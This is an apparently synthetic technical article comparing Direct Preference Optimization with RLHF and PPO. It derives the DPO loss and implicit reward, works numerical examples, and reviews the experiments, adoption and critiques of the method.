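# DPO versus RLHF: the claimed advantages in stability, computing cost and implicit reward

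## How RLHF and DPO train a model on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both train a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. RLHF, the older method, first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgements by scoring each answer. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the judgements with an ordinary classification loss, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

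Both methods begin with a model that can already predict text. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

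In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model, an action is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. This product quickly becomes tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. A log-probability of −40 is normal for a response of a few dozen tokens.

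### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Both methods use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Two of these contractors, shown the same comparison, agreed 72.6% of the time, so a training method should treat each label as uncertain evidence about quality.

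The usual way to do that is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. The whole derivation of DPO depends on this property.

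The Bradley-Terry model is popular, but it does not obviously suit language. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it came from matching players in games, and that language-model data contain only sparse comparisons between a limited number of responses. Standard RLHF and DPO both use Bradley-Terry, so this concern does not favour either.

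### The three stages of RLHF

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000), and the model learns to imitate those answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The second stage fits the reward model $r_\phi$. Engineers take the fine-tuned model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They train this network to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means minimising

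$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labellers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. The models picked the preferred response in 72.4% of comparisons made by those same labellers, who agreed with one another about as often.

In the third stage the policy $\pi_\theta$, which starts as a copy of the reference model, generates its own responses to new prompts, and training pushes it to maximise

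$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This stage uses no human labels; the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here had none. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized.

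Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty and optimised harder against an early reward model, human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

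Generating text means picking discrete tokens, so a program cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. This is where reinforcement learning comes in. The classic choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO generates a batch of responses, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected. The size of that surprise is the advantage, $A_t$. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the batch was generated, PPO maximises the average of

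$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favourable direction on one batch does not improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the updates. Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the batch, while the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the reference model.

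PPO estimates the "expected" reward by training another network, the critic (or value function), which predicts the reward that a partial response will eventually receive. Subtracting this baseline makes the updates much less noisy. However, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also awkward to train, because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward model usually scores only the finished response. These two problems led the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline instead of a critic's estimate. The advantage of every token in response $i$ is then $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. If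 four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO belongs with RLHF rather than DPO because it still generates responses throughout training and needs something to score them.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO aims at the same objective by a different route. Take that objective with any reward function $r$, and write the KL divergence out as an average over the policy's responses. With $r$, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ short for their values at a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the problem is

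$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. That would be a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. So divide it by its own sum, the partition function

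$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and subtract $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. The problem is now

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] - \log Z(x)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum. It scales each response's probability under the reference model up or down according to the response's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. With $\beta = 1$, the same difference in reward increases the ratio by a factor of only about 1.2.

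This closed form was already in the literature when Rafailov and colleagues took it up, but it was hard to use. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of just twenty tokens. Their move was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

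The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so on substitution $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and vanishes:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r^* = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

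What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

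Compare this with the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ above. They are the same loss, except that the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

has replaced the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, remarks that people often miss this point: DPO does learn a reward model, one that happens to have the form of a language model. The implicit reward lacks the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, so it can rank responses to one prompt, but a higher value on one prompt than on another need not mean a better answer.

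Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality, but their proof relies on the exact optimum $\pi^*$, which a network trained on finitely many pairs may not reach.

Ideally, the reference model generates the response pairs for DPO and people label them. More often, practitioners use a public dataset whose responses came from another model. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the data. Each training step then computes the log-probabilities of two existing responses, and the policy does not generate new ones.

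### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The loss has the form $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient comes out as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

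(An appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with chosen and rejected swapped. That is a slip; the main text has it right, and so does Lambert's derivation.)

The bracket on the right sets the direction of a training step, which pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the implicit reward ranks the pair. It is close to 1 when the ranking is wrong by a wide margin and close to 0 when it is right by a wide margin, so pairs that the policy has already learned contribute little to the updates. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole step and also appears inside the sigmoid, where it sets how far the policy must move before a pair's weight becomes small.

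The weight matters a lot. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler objective, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

As an example, take a single preference pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, and suppose that partway through training the log-probabilities are as follows.

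| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −47 | −5 | −0.5 |

The chosen response has become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 148 times less probable. The margin is $0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.7$. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is therefore $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$. The loss is $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.7) \approx 0.33$.

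At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were 0, the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the weight was 0.5. The pair therefore still changes the policy, with about two thirds of its original weight. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.7, the loss would be 1.10 and the weight 0.67.

With the same log-probabilities but $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the margin rises to 3.5 and the weight drops to 0.03, so the pair has almost no effect on the update. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would have to move five times as far from the reference model, in log-probability, to reach the same margin. $\beta$ therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, even though the DPO loss contains no separate penalty term.

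Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO has three advantages over RLHF with PPO. First, it trains more stably, with little tuning of its settings. Second, it needs less computation, because it doesn't require a reward model, a critic or the generation of responses during training. Third, the trained policy is itself a reward model, so the reward for any response can be calculated from two log-probabilities. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeat the first two claims in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

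## The case for DPO

Textbooks still present DPO's advantages much as its inventors did. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes DPO as a stable, offline procedure that keeps an implicit reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same advantages but cautions that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

### Stability without a baseline

The stability argument starts with how reinforcement learning estimates a gradient. PPO is a policy-gradient method, and the simplest such method changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. These updates point in the right direction when averaged over enough responses, but the estimate from a single response can be very noisy. Much of that noise comes from the overall level of the rewards, which doesn't affect which answer is better.

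Suppose a policy generates one of two responses to a prompt with equal probability, and the reward model scores the better one 11 and the worse one 10. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better response, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. Multiplying by the reward gives an update of +5.5 when the policy generates the better response and −5 when it generates the worse. The average is +0.25, the correct gradient, but every individual update is at least twenty times that size, and half of them make the better response less likely. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards makes every update exactly +0.25.

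Rafailov and colleagues show where such a baseline sits in the RLHF objective. Maximising that objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum $\pi^*$, which one can write as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so leaving it out does not change the best policy. But it acts as a baseline, and without it the gradient could have high variance. It is roughly the expected reward of the reference model's responses, with extra weight on the high-scoring ones. If the policy in the example is still identical to the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the term is about 10.6, and the two updates shrink to +0.19 and +0.31.

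Because $Z(x)$ is intractable, PPO has to use its critic as a baseline, and the critic is hard to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the reward of one human-written response, which amounts to estimating an average from a single sample.

DPO needs neither, because any term shared by both rewards in a pair cancels out of its loss. It also computes each pair's gradient exactly, since the responses already exist. The remaining randomness comes from which pairs land in a batch.

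This is a convincing explanation of why PPO can be unstable, but Rafailov and colleagues did not measure gradient variance in either method. The argument also applies most strongly to PPO's critic, and GRPO, introduced the following year, has no critic.

### No generation and fewer networks

The computational argument for DPO is that it runs fewer networks than RLHF with PPO. During its reinforcement learning stage, RLHF with PPO runs four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO runs only the policy and the reference model, and trains only the policy.

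DPO also avoids generating text during training. Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas it can compute all the token probabilities of an existing response in a single pass. Responses in the preference data that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) average 284 tokens, so generating one of average length takes 284 successive passes instead of one.

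*Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for PPO, where a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second. DPO's training loop looks much more like supervised fine-tuning than PPO, but the two stages used different data and the ratio between their figures does not measure DPO's saving.

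The code is also short. Rafailov and colleagues print the loss function in an appendix, and it has fewer than ten lines of working code.

### Every reward as a log-ratio

The claim about the reward rests on a theorem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting the reward to the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses nothing that could be learned from preference data, even though an explicit reward model can assign any score to any response.

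Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under Bradley-Terry. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. All the rewards equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class. No amount of comparison data can distinguish between members of a class, and finding the optimal policy doesn't require distinguishing between them.

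By Theorem 1, every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. In the proof, subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ gives a reward in the same class, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. This new reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by the formula that links a reward to its optimal policy.

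Each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If two such rewards differed by $f(x)$, their policies would satisfy $\pi' = \pi\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies must sum to one over all responses, so $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$ and $f(x) = 0$.

Here is the construction for a prompt with only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. $Z$ is about 3.46 and its logarithm 1.24.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | $r - \log Z$ | Optimal probability |
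|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | −0.24 | 0.393 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.534 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | −1.24 | 0.072 |

The fourth column is the logarithm of the ratio of the fifth column to the second. If the rewards had been 101, 102 and 100, $\log Z$ would have been 100 higher and the last two columns would not have changed.

A DPO policy is always exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. Substituting $\hat r_\theta$ into the definition of $Z(x)$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all responses, which is 1, so the formula for the optimal policy returns $\pi_\theta$ itself. DPO has no second optimisation that could fail, whereas in RLHF, PPO may not find the policy that scores best on the reward model, even if the reward model is good.

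In DPO, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even an untrained copy of the reference model, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere. This optimality therefore doesn't show that the implicit reward matches what people want, which depends on the data and the training.

Proponents also consider the log-ratio useful in practice because it splits into a sum over tokens, giving each token its own share of the reward. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a follow-up by the DPO team, gives a single hand-made example in which a summary with a deliberately inflated job title and salary received unusual token rewards at just those false details.

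### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested how well each method optimises their shared objective. They needed a task with a known true reward, so they had GPT-2-large complete film reviews from openings of two to eight tokens and used an existing sentiment classifier to give more positive reviews a higher reward. The fine-tuned model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 openings. Each set of four formed six pairs, and the classifier's scores determined which completion in each pair was preferred.

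They then made 22 training runs across several methods, including four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both numbers matter because a policy can usually gain reward by drifting further from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

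DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. An inaccurate reward model cannot explain that result, so the weakness must lie in how PPO optimised the reward, as one would expect from the argument about baselines. But the weakness may also be specific to these implementations. Rafailov and colleagues tried one off-the-shelf implementation and improved another by normalising the rewards and tuning the settings further, and a more expert tuner might have improved it again. The task was also an easy test of DPO, since it used a small model and labels without the disagreement found among human raters.

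A more realistic test was summarising Reddit posts, using human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning only on the summaries people preferred barely improved on the starting model.

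DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes $N$ summaries and a reward model picks one. Best-of-$N$ is a strong baseline because it uses a reward model without reinforcement learning, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer by $N$. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned $\beta$ for DPO, so they suggested that the results might understate DPO's performance.

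A four-point gap judged by a language model is weak evidence, so the DPO paper also includes a human evaluation. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly computer scientists with ties to Stanford, compared DPO summaries at temperature 0.25 with PPO summaries at temperature 0. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 64% if the judgements were independent, but two people judged nearly every pair of summaries, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The result is only modest evidence that people preferred DPO.

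In the same study, GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries in 54% of comparisons when also prompted to consider which was more concise, but in only 47% with a simpler prompt that did not mention concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it generally matched human judgments more closely, and because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but DPO's lead is narrow, since PPO comes out ahead under the simpler prompt.

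The gap was wider on text unlike the training data. Rafailov and colleagues gave the two Reddit-trained policies news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to summarise. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the reference summary in 36% of cases and PPO's in 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO never saw, which might have helped it generalise. This test covers only one change of domain, and both policies lost to the reference summaries most of the time.

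The dialogue experiment is the weakest evidence on how DPO compares with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two final replies. They also tested an existing PPO model for the same dataset, from a well-known source, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this stand-in, and was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen in the dataset.

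This is a good result for DPO, but the comparison has no working PPO model. The PPO model's failure does fit the complaint that PPO is hard to get right. GPT-4's judgements also call for caution. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen reply was 11, which GPT-4 called accurate.

These models had at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on models many times larger, and early adopters soon tested this.

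### Why early adopters chose DPO

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, describes the situation when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023: many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and most models that passed for aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning. DPO took until the autumn to catch on, because its users first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step.)

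Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023 by a team at Hugging Face that included Lambert, started the trend. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) wanted to align a small model without human annotation and without generating responses during training. They started from Mistral 7B and took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

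On MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. This comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO, because the two models had different base models and training data. Tunstall and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own outputs. The saving on human labels did not come from DPO, since PPO can use GPT-4's ratings too.

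A smaller experiment in the same work is more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, the Mistral model scored 6.64. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses, lowered the score to 6.19, whereas a round of DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs raised it to 7.00. Learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses clearly improved the model in a way that imitating top-rated responses did not. However, DPO depended on the initial supervised fine-tuning, and without it the model scored only 4.76.

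A month later, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, again included Lambert, and chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation". To their surprise, Zephyr's settings worked at the larger scale, including a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which they found necessary for stable training. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 86.6% to 95.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers judged by GPT-4.

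That answered the question about scale, at least for training stability. But after DPO, the same model's score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, which pulled its average over seven benchmarks down from 73.8 to 72.1.

Meta was the most prominent adopter of DPO. It had trained its previous chat models with rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses for the policy to imitate, followed by PPO (*Llama 2*, 2023). For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, it switched to DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta wanted a simple procedure, and that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Its account is valuable because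 the team had the money and skill to run either method, but Meta published no figures for the comparison.

Meta's method also differed considerably from the one in the 2023 paper. To make training more stable, Meta excluded formatting tokens from the loss, because they could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, and added a term to keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. It repeated the whole procedure six times, each time generating new responses, collecting new human preferences and training mainly on responses from the best recent models. Although Meta had dropped PPO, it still trained an explicit reward model, which was used to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 generated responses for supervised fine-tuning.

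## The case for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning

Critics of DPO accept the derivation that gives it the same optimum as RLHF, but object that the derivation's conditions rarely hold. The policy has to be able to represent the optimum exactly, and the reference model has to give every response nonzero probability. The preference pairs have to compare enough of the possible responses, with labels in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and training has to reach the minimum of the loss.

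In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RLHF often does better than DPO in practice. They first prove that exact optimisation takes both methods to the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios and the policy model can represent the optimum. They also argue from information theory that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and that the responses a policy generates during training add no new human judgements. The extra stage in RLHF can therefore only lose information, so any advantage RLHF has must come from the failure of one of these conditions.

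### Responses that no preference pair contains

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. When training lowers the probability of a rejected response, the lost probability can go to any other response, including one that no person has judged.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a theorem. Their Theorem 4.1 compares two sets of policies. The first contains every policy that RLHF could produce from a given dataset by fitting a reward model as well as possible and then optimising the policy against it exactly. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. They prove that the RLHF set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can reach every policy that RLHF can, and others as well. They also found that PPO outperformed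 DPO on every benchmark they ran.

The first half of the proof follows from the algebra of the implicit reward. Suppose a reward model fits the data as well as possible. The implicit reward of its optimal RLHF policy predicts the same preferences, so the two have the same loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the data better than the best reward model. So the RLHF policy also minimises the DPO loss. DPO is therefore not immune to the errors of reward models, since any policy that PPO finds by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

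For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is chosen and $y_2$ is rejected.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO can favor responses that the reference policy never produces. For example, if the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability and $y_3$ none, and the only preference is for $y_1$ over $y_2$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$, so the policy can give $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ the remaining 0.9. The RLHF optimum gives $y_3$ zero probability because it multiplies each reference probability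 by a factor.

The counterexample depends entirely on that zero. A language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, and the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues explicitly requires nonzero reference probabilities.

If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that puts 0.9 on $y_3$ is now optimal for a reward model that scores $y_3$ about 0.61 higher than $y_1$, and $y_2$ far below both. This reward model fits the data perfectly, since no comparison involves $y_3$, and PPO would then arrive at the same bad policy. More generally, every DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the two sets in Theorem 4.1 are identical when all reference probabilities are positive.

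The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safer on language models. In practice, the comparison depends on which of the many possible solutions each method tends to find, and PPO has a plausible advantage there. It generates responses from outside the dataset during training, so the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies to them directly, whereas DPO trains only on the responses in its pairs.

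Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small synthetic test. It has eight prompts and eight responses, with one best response for each prompt, and the preference data cover only some of the possible pairs. The policy and the reward model are small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data did not cover it. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best responses.

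Unlike the counterexample, this test shows DPO favouring an unseen response that started with a positive probability. It is only an illustration with two tiny networks, and a reward model that overrated unseen responses more strongly could have led PPO to favour them too. The concern also applies to language models, because almost every possible response to a prompt is missing from the data.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

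DPO can go wrong even if its training data cover every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can happen with unlimited data, correct label proportions and exact optimisation, if the policy is not flexible enough to represent the true optimum. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it cannot represent every possible set of probabilities.

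In that situation DPO finds the best available compromise. For a single prompt, it chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$, $p_\theta$ is the probability predicted by the implicit reward, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If some policy fits every comparison, the counts don't matter, because the sum can reach zero. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best, at the expense of the rest.

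Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The policy can only make A more likely relative to C by making B, the best response, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but lowers the probability of B in doing so. Here are the results for $\beta = 1$.

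| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

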